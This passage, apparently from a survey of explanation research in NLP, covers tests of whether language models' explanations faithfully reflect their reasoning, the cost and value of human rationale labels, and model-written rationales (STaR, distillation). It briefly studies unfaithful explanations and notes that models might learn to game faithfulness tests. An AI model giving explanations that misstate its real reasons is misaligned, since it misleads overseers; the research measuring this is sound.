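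The table shows the percentage of test examples in which each test detected an unfaithful explanation. The designs are from Hase and colleagues. The ComVE task is to decide which of two sentences goes against common sense.

| Design | Insertion: e-SNLI | Insertion: CoS-E | Insertion: ComVE | Rebuilt input: e-SNLI | Rebuilt input: ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, no answer given | 34.6 | 51.1 | 48.2 | 7.7 | 36.9 |
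| Joint, written for its answer | 31.1 | 48.6 | 42.9 | 7.8 | 40.3 |
| Two-stage, no answer given | 35.6 | 59.0 | 48.7 | 9.7 | 22.7 |
| Two-stage, written for each answer | 37.0 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 9.3 | 28.5 |

Joint models failed the insertion test less often than the matching two-stage models, by 0.5 to 9 points. On rebuilt ComVE inputs, the joint models failed more often, by 12 to 14 points. Together with the LAS results, these findings give no general reason to expect either design to be more faithful.

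These percentages aren't overall rates of unfaithfulness, because trying more insertions would find more failures and the program could rebuild fewer than half of the e-SNLI inputs. An inserted word might also change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but didn't check.

### Mentioning what matters and leaving out the rest

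A model can pass the insertion test every time by repeating its whole input as the explanation. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) therefore also checked how often explanations mention insertions that made no difference. They also objected to treating influence as all or nothing, because a word that raises an answer's probability from 49 to 51 per cent may change the model's choice, while one that raises it from 1 to 49 per cent doesn't.

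The correlational counterfactual test (CCT) measures an inserted word's influence as half the sum of the absolute changes in the answer probabilities. In one example, a carriage has four horses and the hypothesis is that they are scrawny. Calling the horses "joyous" cut the probability of "neutral" from 75.0 to 4.9 per cent and raised "contradiction" from 23.6 to 94.4, while "entailment" stayed at 0.1. The influence is therefore about 70 percentage points, or 0.70. The CCT score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this influence and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word.

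The two tests can rank the same datasets differently. The largest Llama 2 model's explanations left out 24 per cent of the influential words on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with long explanations, and 29 per cent on e-SNLI. But the CCT score was only 0.08 on ECQA, compared with 0.41 on e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations tended to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned words whether or not those words had influenced the answer.

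Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, introduced a simpler version called Phi-CCT, which needs only the model's text. Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. Phi-CCT is the correlation between I and M. Suppose 100 insertions give these results:

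| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Did not change the answer | 20 | 40 | 60 |

For two yes-or-no variables, the correlation is the product of the two counts where influence and mention agree, minus the product of the other two, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

$$\text{Phi-CCT}=\operatorname{corr}(I,M)=\frac{30\times40-10\times20}{\sqrt{40\times60\times50\times50}}=\frac{1000}{2449}\approx0.41$$

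A score of 1 would mean that the words mentioned in explanations are exactly those that changed an answer, and 0 would mean that whether a word is mentioned is unrelated to whether it changed an answer. In this example, the original insertion test would measure only the share of influential words that appeared in explanations, which is 30 of 40, or 75 per cent. Across the models and settings in the 2025 study, Phi-CCT accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in CCT scores, while the original test accounted for 9 per cent.

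Phi-CCT depends heavily on how often insertions change the answer. Suppose the explanations still mention 75 per cent of the influential words and a third of the others, but only 40 insertions in 1,000 change the answer. The score drops to 0.17, even though both rates of mention are the same as before. This is a practical problem because random insertions rarely change the answer. On ComVE, only 1.4 per cent of them changed one large model's answer, so Phi-CCT favoured short explanations that mention little.

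Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed another measure, F-AUROC. They ask a model for explanations of several lengths, plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned, and measure the area under the outline of the points. The score runs from 0.5, when mentions are unrelated to influence, to 1. In the example, explanations of a single length would score 0.71 whether influential insertions made up 40 per cent of the total or 4 per cent.

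### Larger models, and reasons that people share

The 2025 study covered 75 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and used 20,000 insertions per dataset. Within each family, larger models gave more faithful explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank had found no clear effect of size, but they tested 11 models on only 100 examples per task and used different measures. The 2025 finding is better supported, at least for insertion tests on common-sense tasks.

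Imitating people didn't always make explanations less faithful. Some models in the study copied the style of human explanations in their prompts, while others had been trained to follow instructions. The first group did better on e-SNLI and the second on ECQA, perhaps mainly because their explanations differed in length. Siegel and colleagues suggest that when a problem has one natural solution and the model is competent, the reason people would give may also be the model's reason, so imitation produces a faithful explanation by coincidence. Imitation wouldn't do this when a model uses a shortcut or a reason that people would disapprove of, which is when faithfulness matters most. Tests on ordinary questions could therefore make models look more faithful than they are.

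The insertion tests have other gaps. They usually add a single adjective or adverb, so they provide little evidence about how a model uses nouns, numbers or whole arguments. If the input already contains a sufficient reason, adding a second may not change the decision even though the model relies on both. The program searches the explanation only for the inserted word or a close variant, so it misses synonyms. It would also pass an explanation that calls the word irrelevant or makes no sense. A model trained to score well on these tests might learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs.

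### Consistent outputs or inner workings

Parcalabescu and Frank object that none of these tests measures faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with one another, which shows whether the model is self-consistent but not how it computed the answer. A model could use separate sets of parameters for its answer and its explanation and still be consistent.

They also found that existing tests give conflicting results. On e-SNLI, between 1 and 65 per cent of one Llama 2 model's explanations passed, depending on the test. Some of that spread is expected, because some tests evaluate explanations written after the answer and others evaluate reasoning written before it. Results also varied noticeably between repeated runs.

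Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. A score of 1 means the patterns match. The measure doesn't require inserting words and comes closer to the model's processing, but it takes about four minutes per example. Parcalabescu and Frank say it still measures only self-consistency.

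Siegel and colleagues replied in their 2024 study that changing the input does reveal something about the model's reasoning. If adding "joyous" changes the answer probabilities, the answer depends on that word in that context, and an explanation can report or omit this. Looking inside a model isn't necessarily more reliable. One method searched a model's internal activity for signs of knowledge, but later work found that it often picked up unrelated features.

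An insertion test can show that an explanation left out something the answer depended on, which is enough to catch an unfaithful explanation in most cases. It can't show how the model used the inserted word, so a good score doesn't establish that the rest of the explanation is accurate. Siegel and colleagues think a robust measure may have to combine tests of behaviour with tests of the model's internals.

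## From 2020: what explanation labels cost and what they buy

A model may learn something about a task from a person's explanations, even though they can't record how the model reaches its decisions. If they make the model's answers more accurate, they may be worth paying annotators for, even when the model's own explanations are unfaithful. From 2020, researchers weighed that benefit against the cost and examined whether human explanations contain information that a model can use.

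### Where explanation labels come from

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets that pair examples with explanations in words. People, mostly crowd workers, made more than 90 per cent of them. The exceptions include VQA-E, which has software-generated explanations, and a set of political claims with explanations taken from the conclusions of published fact-checks. All but one of the datasets were in English. Their sizes varied widely, as the table shows.

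| Dataset | Task | Explanations | Annotators | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | How two sentences are related | Highlights and sentences | Crowd | about 569,000 |
| VCR | Questions about pictures | Sentences | Crowd | about 290,000 |
| HateXplain | Detecting hate speech | Highlights | Crowd | 20,148 |
| SCAT | Translating documents | Highlights | Experts | about 14,000 |
| Evidence Inference | Results of medical trials | Highlights | Experts | 10,137 |
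| SciFact | Checking claims against a text | Highlights | Experts | 995 |
| Phishing emails | Detecting fraud | Sentences | Crowd and researchers | 7, with 30 to 35 explanations each |

SCAT is the largest set that only experts annotated, and e-SNLI is about 40 times its size, probably because of the expert time required. Wiegreffe and Marasović list only 125 medical examples with all the evidence marked. Annotating those would take about 65 hours at the *ERASER* rate of 31 minutes each. That is enough examples to test a model but not to train one.

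Some highlights were originally collected for other purposes. The marked sentences in MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages, were meant to confirm that each question needs more than one sentence to answer. When annotators did mark reasons, some were told to mark words that support the label and others to mark words that are essential to it. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that the wording of the instructions affects what people mark.

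Instructions can even make the amount of highlighting depend on the label. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) compared highlights from six datasets. In one, annotators marked personal attacks in comments by Wikipedia editors, highlighting about 35 per cent of the words in comments with an attack and under 5 per cent in the others, where there was nothing to mark. In e-SNLI, highlights cover close to 40 per cent of the words for entailments but 16 per cent for neutral pairs, where annotators could mark only the hypothesis. A model that reads only the highlighted words could therefore learn to guess the label from how many there are, which is a form of label leakage.

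### Half an hour of highlighting or a day of labelling

*ER-Test* gives the most direct comparison of costs and benefits. The researchers trained a language model with a combined loss. Its explanation loss compares the human highlights with a gradient-based score for how much each word influenced the answer. Suppose a review reads "The plot is truly dreadful" and the annotator highlighted only the last word. The targets are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the model's scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, the differences are 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the mean absolute error is 0.2. Because this loss contains a gradient, each training step takes extra compute, as with the penalty of Ross and colleagues.

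The model learned to judge sentiment from SST, a collection of short extracts from film reviews. The researchers then tested it on other extracts from SST and on three out-of-distribution collections, including the full-length film reviews from 2007. They also trained models on e-SNLI and tested them on MultiNLI. The table gives the average and standard deviation over three training runs, measured as accuracy for reviews and F1 for sentence pairs. The explanation loss in these results is mean absolute error.

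| Test data | Labels only | Labels and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| SST extracts (familiar) | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 94.1 ± 0.4 |
| Amazon product reviews | 90.7 ± 1.4 | 92.0 ± 0.3 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 94.6 ± 0.3 |
| Full-length film reviews | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 95.5 ± 1.3 |
| e-SNLI (familiar) | 76.2 ± 1.3 | 78.8 ± 1.0 |
| MultiNLI | 46.2 ± 4.4 | 52.4 ± 4.5 |

Highlights made no difference on familiar reviews but helped on all three unfamiliar collections. They also made the results on reviews more consistent. The largest gain, 5.7 points on full-length reviews, is uncertain because the label-only models' accuracy there had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. In another test, which used film reviews that people had edited to reverse their sentiment, label-only models were 3.3 points less accurate than on the original reviews, and models trained with highlights were 1.3 points less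 accurate.

The benefit also depended on which explanation loss was used. One alternative requires only that highlighted words score higher than the rest. It gave the best result on MultiNLI, 55.3, but cut accuracy on full-length film reviews to 84.5 per cent, well below the result of training on labels alone. On reviews like those in the training data, every loss gave almost the same results, so a developer with no out-of-distribution data couldn't have told which one to use.

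To find out what highlights cost, the researchers timed 178 workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers annotated 200 extracts, with three people on each.

| Job | Seconds per extract | Extracts per hour at that speed | Extracts per hour in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the label | 141 | 26 | 77 |
| Highlight, with the label given | 110 | 33 | 98 |
| Do both | 263 | 14 | 42 |

The researchers then started with 1,000 labelled extracts and compared three ways to use more annotation time: highlighting the extracts that already had labels, labelling new ones, or labelling and highlighting new ones. With up to about five hours, highlighting existing extracts gave the best accuracy on unfamiliar reviews. About 30 minutes of this highlighting matched the accuracy from roughly 24 hours of labelling new extracts. The benefit then levelled off, and with more time, labelling and highlighting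 new extracts worked better than only labelling them.

### What the half hour would cost

The hourly annotation rates in the experiment are three times those calculated from the measured times. According to the appendix, three workers annotated each extract, but there is no explanation of the rates. They would make sense if an "hour" meant an hour of three people working at once on different extracts. On that assumption, this is what the two options would cost at a wage of $10 an hour.

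| | Highlight existing extracts | Label new extracts |
|---|---|---|
| Stated time | 0.5 hours | 24 hours |
| Extracts | 49 | 1,848 |
| Paid time | 1.5 hours | 72 hours |
| Wages | $15 | $720 |
| Wages including the first 1,000 labels | $405 | $1,110 |

The highlights take about a forty-eighth as much time as the extra labels. However, they are useful only on extracts that already have labels, and the first 1,000 labels would take another 39 hours. For a project that starts from nothing, highlighting instead of adding the extra labels would reduce the total annotation time by a factor of 2.7. Collecting three opinions on every extract would triple all these times and leave the ratios unchanged.

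The times per extract are probably too long. The extracts average 19 words, yet workers took more than two minutes to decide whether each was favourable. In 2007, the slowest annotator needed about 100 seconds to label a review of several hundred words. Breaks and time spent reading instructions may account for some of the difference. The conclusion doesn't depend much on these times, though, because 49 highlighted extracts were as useful as 1,848 labelled ones. Highlighting could take more than 30 times as long per extract as labelling and still take less time overall.

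A more serious problem is that the timed workers didn't make the highlights used in training. The researchers reused highlights that came with the data, which Carton and colleagues had derived from SST's sentiment ratings. SST has a rating for every phrase in each sentence, from single words upwards. Carton and colleagues' program highlighted a phrase if its rating was stronger than that of any smaller phrase inside it. If "funny" has a rating of 1 and "very funny" has a rating of 2, for example, the program highlights "very funny". Rating every phrase takes far more work than highlighting a few, and may produce more thorough highlights. The 30-minute figure therefore combines the time needed to make one kind of highlight with the benefit of another.

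Comparing the time needed to reach the same accuracy can also make a small benefit look large. If labelling more film extracts barely improves accuracy on restaurant reviews, matching even a slight gain from highlights requires many more extracts.

### Fewer highlights, or a list of words

Highlighting 5 per cent of the extracts could work as well as highlighting them all, at least when the researchers picked extracts in which no word had strongly influenced a model trained only on labels. Accuracy was then 92.4 per cent on Amazon reviews, 94.3 on Yelp and 96.5 on full-length film reviews, compared with 91.6, 93.4 and 92.4 for a random 5 per cent.

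More highlights often lowered accuracy. With a random 15 per cent of extracts highlighted, accuracy was below that of label-only training on all three collections, and with 50 per cent it was about the same or slightly lower. When the researchers highlighted the half that the label-only model had been least sure about, accuracy fell below 80 per cent on all three and varied enormously between runs. The appendix suggests a possible reason. In these experiments, highlighted extracts contributed only to the explanation loss and the others only to the label loss. Highlighting half of the extracts would therefore leave half of the labels unused, and choosing the hardest half would remove the most informative ones. A different training procedure might avoid the problem.

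For some tasks, a list of words can replace the annotators. The researchers combined two existing dictionaries of emotional words and had a program highlight every match. Models trained on these highlights scored 92.0 per cent on Amazon reviews, 94.1 on Yelp and 95.8 on full-length film reviews, about a point higher in each case than with human highlights on the same extracts. Human highlights were slightly better for the edited reviews. Sentiment is an easy case because it depends so much on single words. A dictionary would be little help in deciding whether one sentence contradicts another.

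Lists can also mark words that a model should ignore. Hate-speech detectors often react to group names, such as "Muslim" or "gay", even in harmless sentences. The researchers trained a detector on posts from a white-supremacist forum, with a list of group names to be ignored. The loss that compares only the order of the scores raised accuracy on posts from another site, Gab, from 89.4 to 92.8 per cent. It also reduced a measure of how unevenly false alarms fell on different groups from 1.09 to 0.59. The other four losses made that measure worse.

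### When an explanation can help

Written explanations had a weaker record. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) reviewed earlier studies that trained networks to write explanations alongside their answers, and found no improvement in task accuracy. They distinguish three uses for an explanation: a target the model learns to produce, as in joint training; an input it reads before answering; and a constraint on what it learns, as in the contrast documents of 2007.

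They argue that an explanation can help only if it lets the model work out something relevant that it couldn't work out as well from the input alone. A large language model may already know the fact in the explanation or be able to infer what the task requires.

To test this, they invented a task in which they controlled the missing information. Each example is a list of 20 numbers, and the model must decide whether one number appears more often than another. The first entry is a code for two pairs of numbers, and the second entry determines which pair to compare. For example, code 962 stands for the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27). If the second entry selects the first pair, the label is 1 when the list contains more 80s than 40s. The explanation for an example is its code followed by the four numbers in its pairs.

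Their model doesn't learn to write explanations. It searches for relevant ones from the training set and reads them with the new example. If e is an explanation and x is the example, the probability of answer y is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{e}p(y\mid x,e)\,p(e\mid x)$$

where the sum covers the best matches. Suppose the search gives one explanation a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2, and the classifier's probability for label 1 is 0.9 with the first and 0.4 with the second. The combined probability is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80. The model never reads an example's own explanation, which might give away the label and wouldn't exist for new examples.

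With 500 codes and 5,000 training examples, a model without explanations was right only a little over 60 per cent of the time, while accuracy with explanations was above 98 per cent. Without explanations, ten times as many examples raised accuracy only to 87 per cent. Explained examples would therefore be the better purchase here even if each cost ten times as much as an unexplained one. They might cost much less than that, since the ten examples with each code share one explanation. But when there were only a few codes and hundreds of examples of each, the model learned the rules from the examples alone, and explanations did not improve accuracy.

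Small changes to the set-up removed the benefit. Without the code in each example, the model couldn't find the right explanations, and accuracy fell to 55 per cent. Training the search and the classifier together from the start also failed, because each depends on the other, as the selector and predictor do in highlighting networks.

An explanation that is clear to a person can be useless to a model that hasn't learned how to interpret it. When Hase and Bansal shortened the explanation to the two numbers that mattered, which a person would find clearer, accuracy was only about 75 per cent. They suggest that the model couldn't recognise the two extra numbers as instructions because they looked like more of the list.

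The method brought no significant improvement on three real datasets. On the full e-SNLI training set, accuracy was 91.1 per cent without explanations and 91.4 with them. The other two datasets, SemEval and TACRED, require a model to identify how two things in a sentence are related. TACRED had 169 explanations for 68,124 training examples and SemEval had 203 for 7,016, so the method had few explanations to search. A shortage of explanations can't account for the e-SNLI result, because every example in that dataset has one. With 5,000 TACRED examples, adding explanations raised accuracy by 0.3 points, within the margin of error, while adding 5,000 more labelled examples raised it by 1.3.

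Hase and Bansal expect that as language models store more knowledge, explanations will have less to add, but the models will also get better at using explanations.

### Highlights that mislead a model

A highlight can't supply facts from outside the input, but it can direct a model to the right part of it. This works only if the highlighted words contain enough evidence. Carton and colleagues measured that with a score called sufficiency:

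$$\text{sufficiency}=1-\max\big(0,\;p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x,\alpha)\big)$$

Here ŷ is the model's answer for the full text x, and α marks the highlighted words. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 from the full text and 0.90 from the highlighted words alone, sufficiency is 0.95.

An empty highlight can also score high. If the model gives the same answer a probability of 0.85 when it reads no text, an empty highlight has a sufficiency of 0.90. The researchers therefore rescale the score so that an empty highlight gets 0 and the full text gets 1. In this example, a sufficiency of 0.95 becomes (0.95 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = 0.5. The correction matters for the Wikipedia comments, where the model predicts no attack unless it detects one. Before rescaling, the nearly empty highlights on harmless comments scored very well.

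Human highlights often had low sufficiency, but the annotator wasn't always at fault. In one example, the annotator was given the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997 and highlighted the release date but not the title, so the highlighted words didn't show which album they were about. In another example, the highlighted words "sits" and "laying" were enough for a person to see that two sentences about a man on a couch conflict, but not for the model.

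The researchers also removed highlighted words at random to see how quickly sufficiency fell. It fell slowly for film reviews, because they usually contain several phrases that support the same verdict. This fits the 2007 finding that a random share of an annotator's phrases was still useful, and it means an annotator can safely stop before highlighting every such phrase. Sufficiency fell faster for questions about a passage, where one sentence may make sense only with another, so the annotator needs to highlight both.

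Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, examined the consequences for training. On MultiRC, where a model decides whether a proposed answer to a question is correct, BERT was 68 per cent accurate with the full passage and 74 per cent with only the sentences that people had marked. Of the 26 per cent it got wrong with the marked sentences, it would have got about a quarter right with the full passage. By my calculation, using only the marked sentences corrected about 13 answers in every 100 and made about 7 wrong.

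Removing words from the highlights did much more harm than adding the same number of irrelevant ones. The highlights lost their advantage over the full passage once about 40 per cent of their words were gone. An ordinary explanation loss penalises both mistakes equally, so the researchers tried giving more weight to the highlighted words to increase the penalty for missing one. They also tried selecting whole sentences, and tagging words as important or unimportant without hiding any from the part of the model that answers.

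The table shows accuracy for these methods on MultiRC, on e-SNLI and on FEVER, which involves checking claims against Wikipedia.

| Dataset | BERT, labels only | Ordinary training on highlights | Best new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

Ordinary training on highlights lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets. The best new versions improved on label-only training in all three, though the gain on e-SNLI was not significant. These gains are probably overstated, because the versions were the best of 72 for MultiRC and FEVER and of 36 for e-SNLI. Training so many versions also takes a lot of compute, which adds to the cost of the highlights. However, in a comparison across all the versions, giving highlighted words more weight still added 1.7 points on MultiRC and 0.7 on FEVER. Ignoring the highlights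 that led BERT to a wrong answer didn't help, possibly because it left less data to learn from.

Accuracy improved, but the explanation became weaker because all three of the best versions used tags instead of hiding words. The highlight therefore no longer guarantees which words the answer came from.

### Written reasons without a reason in them

Written explanations can have flaws that are easy to miss in a large dataset. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, sorted all 1,221 rationales in one part of CoS-E by whether they gave useful background knowledge and whether they revealed the answer.

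| | Gives away the answer | Doesn't give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| No background knowledge | 44.8% | 43.7% |

Over 88 per cent of the rationales therefore added no background. For example, one rationale for why a person would like a large house was "This word is most relevant". By contrast, a question about a basketball with a hole in it had the rationale "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it", which explains why the ball can't be full of air without naming that option.

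ECQA has explanations for the same questions as CoS-E, but its annotators had to justify the right option and reject each wrong one. Crowd workers who compared the two sets on 120 questions found background knowledge in 86 per cent of ECQA's explanations and 30 per cent of CoS-E's. Better instructions can therefore produce better explanations, although longer explanations presumably take more time to write.

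The ECQA rationales also gave away the answer more often, in 83 per cent of cases compared with 43 per cent. The order of their sentences was also a clue, because the correct option always comes first. A model trained with 5 per cent of these rationales was 94 per cent accurate when it read new ones in their original order and 77 per cent accurate when their sentences were shuffled. Shuffling the sentences before training removes that clue at no extra cost.

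The quality of explanations is difficult to judge. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement between judges, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Among the crowd workers who compared the two datasets, kappa was only 0.43 on which rationales gave background knowledge and 0.26 to 0.30 on whether a rationale gave away the answer. Among three of the researchers, who judged 100 CoS-E rationales, it was 0.65 and 0.84. Among workers in *ER-Test*, it was 0.70 to 0.74 on the sentiment of an extract. Checking a batch of explanations may therefore need trained reviewers, which adds to the cost.

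### Good reasons help when the model can read them

Sun and colleagues also report that adding only 5 per cent of the rationales during training can improve accuracy by 47 per cent. This is a relative increase, measured on the 59 CoS-E questions whose rationales gave background knowledge without giving away the answer. Accuracy on them rose from 40.7 to 59.9 per cent, or about 11 more correct answers.

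The model got those answers right with the help of a human rationale. The researchers had trained it on questions with rationales, and they supplied a rationale with each test question too. When the test questions came without rationales, models trained on rationales did worse than a model trained without them, which scored 57.0 per cent over all the test questions. Models trained with 5 per cent of the rationales scored about 54. Those trained with all of them scored 48.2 for CoS-E and 38.1 for ECQA, probably because they had come to rely on the rationales.

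This arrangement suits a system that works alongside an expert, but not one that has to answer alone. Someone would have to write a rationale for every new question, and anyone who can do that can usually answer the question. Hase and Bansal warn that the benefit of human labelling can then be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

Sun and colleagues also tested models on QuaRTz, a set of questions about everyday physical relationships, such as whether a box of feathers is lighter than a box of bricks. Each question comes with a general statement, in the feathers example one about density and weight, that doesn't reveal the answer. A model trained without the statements scored 70.9 per cent. A model trained with all of them, and given one with each test question, scored 81.5. But models trained with 5 to 30 per cent of the statements scored between 67.9 and 71.5, so a small number of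 good explanations was not enough on this task.

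## From 2020: rationales written by models

Explanations written by people are expensive, and many of those in CoS-E contain no reason at all. From 2020, researchers needed far fewer of them, because large language models could already write fluently and had a good deal of general knowledge. Given a few example explanations, such a model could write more, which researchers could use to train a smaller model or to train the same model further.

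### Explaining on request

Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, trained T5 to explain its answers only when asked. T5's inputs and outputs are both text, so even a class label is a word, such as "negative" for a film review. To request an explanation, they put "explain" before the review and extended the target to "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Examples without an explanation had neither addition. One model could therefore learn from a dataset where every example had a label but only some had explanations, without an extra branch or a second loss to weight.

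The researchers kept all the labels but removed most of the explanations to see how many the model needed. On e-SNLI, accuracy hardly changed, while BLEU fell gradually. With only 100 explanations, the largest version (11 billion parameters) still scored higher on BLEU than the best earlier system, which was trained on the whole dataset. On CoS-E, neither accuracy nor BLEU fell, even with close to 100 explanations, though the standard on that dataset is low.

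The model needed many more examples to learn highlighting, which meant copying out each passage that supported its answer. On film reviews, it did reasonably well with 1,000 highlighted reviews, but its score fell almost to zero as the number approached 100. On MultiRC, it did reasonably well with 10,000 examples and scored zero with fewer. Narang and colleagues suggest that listing many passages takes more supervision than writing one sentence. People mark a passage faster than they write a sentence, but 100 sentences would probably have cost less than the highlights this model needed.

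Crowd workers also judged 100 explanations from each dataset. The table gives the percentage that most of the five judges accepted as support for the label when the model had been trained on all the available explanations.

| Dataset | Written or marked by people | Produced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 78 | 90 |
| CoS-E | 16 | 30 |
| Film reviews | 99 | 94 |
| MultiRC | 51 | 50 |

The model could also explain answers in a dataset that had no explanations. The researchers trained it on e-SNLI with explanations and on MultiNLI with labels only, and crowd workers accepted 82 per cent of its explanations for MultiNLI. In 2018, Camburu and colleagues had found that under 2 per cent of their network's explanations for MultiNLI were correct. The gap is very large, even though the tests aren't equivalent, because the older network had no MultiNLI labels and the 2020 judges only had to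 say whether an explanation supported the predicted label. Transfer from e-SNLI to common-sense questions was less reliable, and worked only after the researchers made the two formats look alike.

The explanation still comes after the answer. Narang and colleagues warn that the model could simply make up something that sounds reasonable.

### Filling in the missing explanations

In *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2020) treated a missing explanation as a hidden variable, something that helps to determine the label but isn't recorded in the data. The probability of a label is then a sum over explanations, as in Hase and Bansal's method, but here the sum covers every possible sentence and can't be computed. The researchers therefore trained two models in turn. One generates an explanation from an input and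 its label, and the other predicts the label from the input and an explanation. The first model is then trained to generate explanations that help the second. The datasets had between 1,806 and 68,006 labelled examples, but people supplied only 70 to 203 explanations per dataset.

F1 rose by 1.2 to 2.8 points over BERT trained on labels alone. When the researchers replaced 80 per cent of the words in the explanations with random ones, F1 fell below BERT's in both tests, so the content of the explanations mattered. However, Hase and Bansal found no significant gain on two of the same datasets. For a new input, the predictor uses ten explanations retrieved from similar training examples to choose a label. The writer then explains that label, so the user sees an explanation that the predictor did not use.

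*Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) used only 48 explained examples per task. Crowd workers rated the plausibility of explanations across four tasks. Those from GPT-3, a large language model, averaged 51 out of 100, compared with 76 for those written by people. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 43, about 15 points more than a smaller version of the same model. These scores cover only questions that the models answered correctly.

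### Keeping the rationales that work

In *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a model produces most of its own training rationales. The researchers started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They had 9,741 common-sense questions with answers, from the collection that CoS-E explains, but only ten written rationales. The method repeats four steps:

1. The model reads the ten examples, then writes a rationale and an answer for every training question.
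2. A program keeps the rationales that led to the right answer.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model receives the right answer as a hint and writes a new rationale. If this one ends in the right answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint.
4. The program trains a fresh copy of the original model on everything it kept, and that copy writes the next round.

Without the third step, the model would never learn from the questions it can't yet answer. The table compares accuracy on the common-sense questions and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

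| Method | Common-sense questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| A few example rationales, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Training on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On the common-sense questions, STaR scored close to a GPT-3 model 30 times larger, which was trained only on answers and got 73.0 per cent. STaR's final training set included rationales for 87 per cent of these questions, but for only 29 per cent of the mathematics problems because the model solved so few of them.

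A right answer doesn't guarantee a sound rationale. Suppose a model reasons well on 400 of 1,000 questions and guesses on the other 600. With five options per question, it guesses 120 correctly, so 120 of the 520 rationales that the program keeps, or 23 per cent, are unsound. With yes-or-no questions, it would guess 300 correctly, and 43 per cent would be unsound. Zelikman and colleagues list this as a limitation and call filtering out bad reasoning an open problem. Rationales written with hints have a related weakness. The model sees the answer before it writes them, so they are justifications, like those of the e-SNLI annotators, but they appear in the training data as if they had led the model to the answer.

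Crowd workers were nevertheless 74 per cent more likely to prefer STaR's rationales to the human-written ones in CoS-E for the same questions. The researchers see this as a sign of how hard it is to get good rationales from crowd workers. The method also has to start with a model that is right more often than chance. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't get started even on arithmetic.

### A large model teaches a small one

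Very large models are expensive to run, so developers often use them to train smaller ones, a process called distillation. The small model usually learns only the large model's answers, but *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) also trains it on the large model's reasons.

In one example, a girl has 16 square feet of carpet, and the problem is to find how much more she needs for a room 11 feet by 15. The answer is (11 × 15) − 16. A small model trained only on answers would need many such problems to learn how to calculate an area. The large model's rationale includes the rule that area is length times width, which the small model can learn directly.

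The large model was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. It read about ten examples with rationales written by people, then wrote rationales for the training data. The small model was a version of T5 with 220 million parameters. Each training input appeared twice, once with a prefix that asked for the label and once with a prefix that asked for the rationale. Training minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

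where each term is the average loss for its own task and λ sets the weight of the rationales. This is joint training, with a machine as the annotator.

The table compares three ways to train the small model. In the middle method, the model learned to write the rationale and then the label as one text. The last column gives the share of the training data with which training on separate tasks beat label-only training on the full set.

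| Dataset | Labels only | Rationale, then label | Separate tasks | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 88.4 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 12.5% |
| ANLI (harder sentence pairs) | 43.6 | 43.5 | 49.6 | 25% |
| Common-sense questions | 62.2 | 61.4 | 63.3 | 75% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 62.6 | 63.0 | 65.5 | 80% |

Training on labels and rationales as separate tasks gave the best accuracy on all four datasets, while training on a single text containing both was slightly worse than training on labels alone on two. The single text also makes the small model generate the rationale before the label, so the difference could come from the order as well as from combining the tasks. Shi and colleagues also found that separate examples worked better than one text, and in their experiment the label came first, so separating the tasks seems to help in either order.

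Rationales could replace seven eighths of the labelled pairs on e-SNLI, but only a fifth of the labelled arithmetic problems. The quality of the rationales matters. When a model with 20 billion parameters wrote them instead of PaLM, the gain on ANLI shrank from 6.0 to 4.6 points and the gain on arithmetic fell from 2.9 to 0.4.

On e-SNLI, the small model outperformed PaLM after training on 0.1 per cent of the dataset. PaLM had only about ten examples in its prompt to learn the task from, so the result is less surprising than it sounds.

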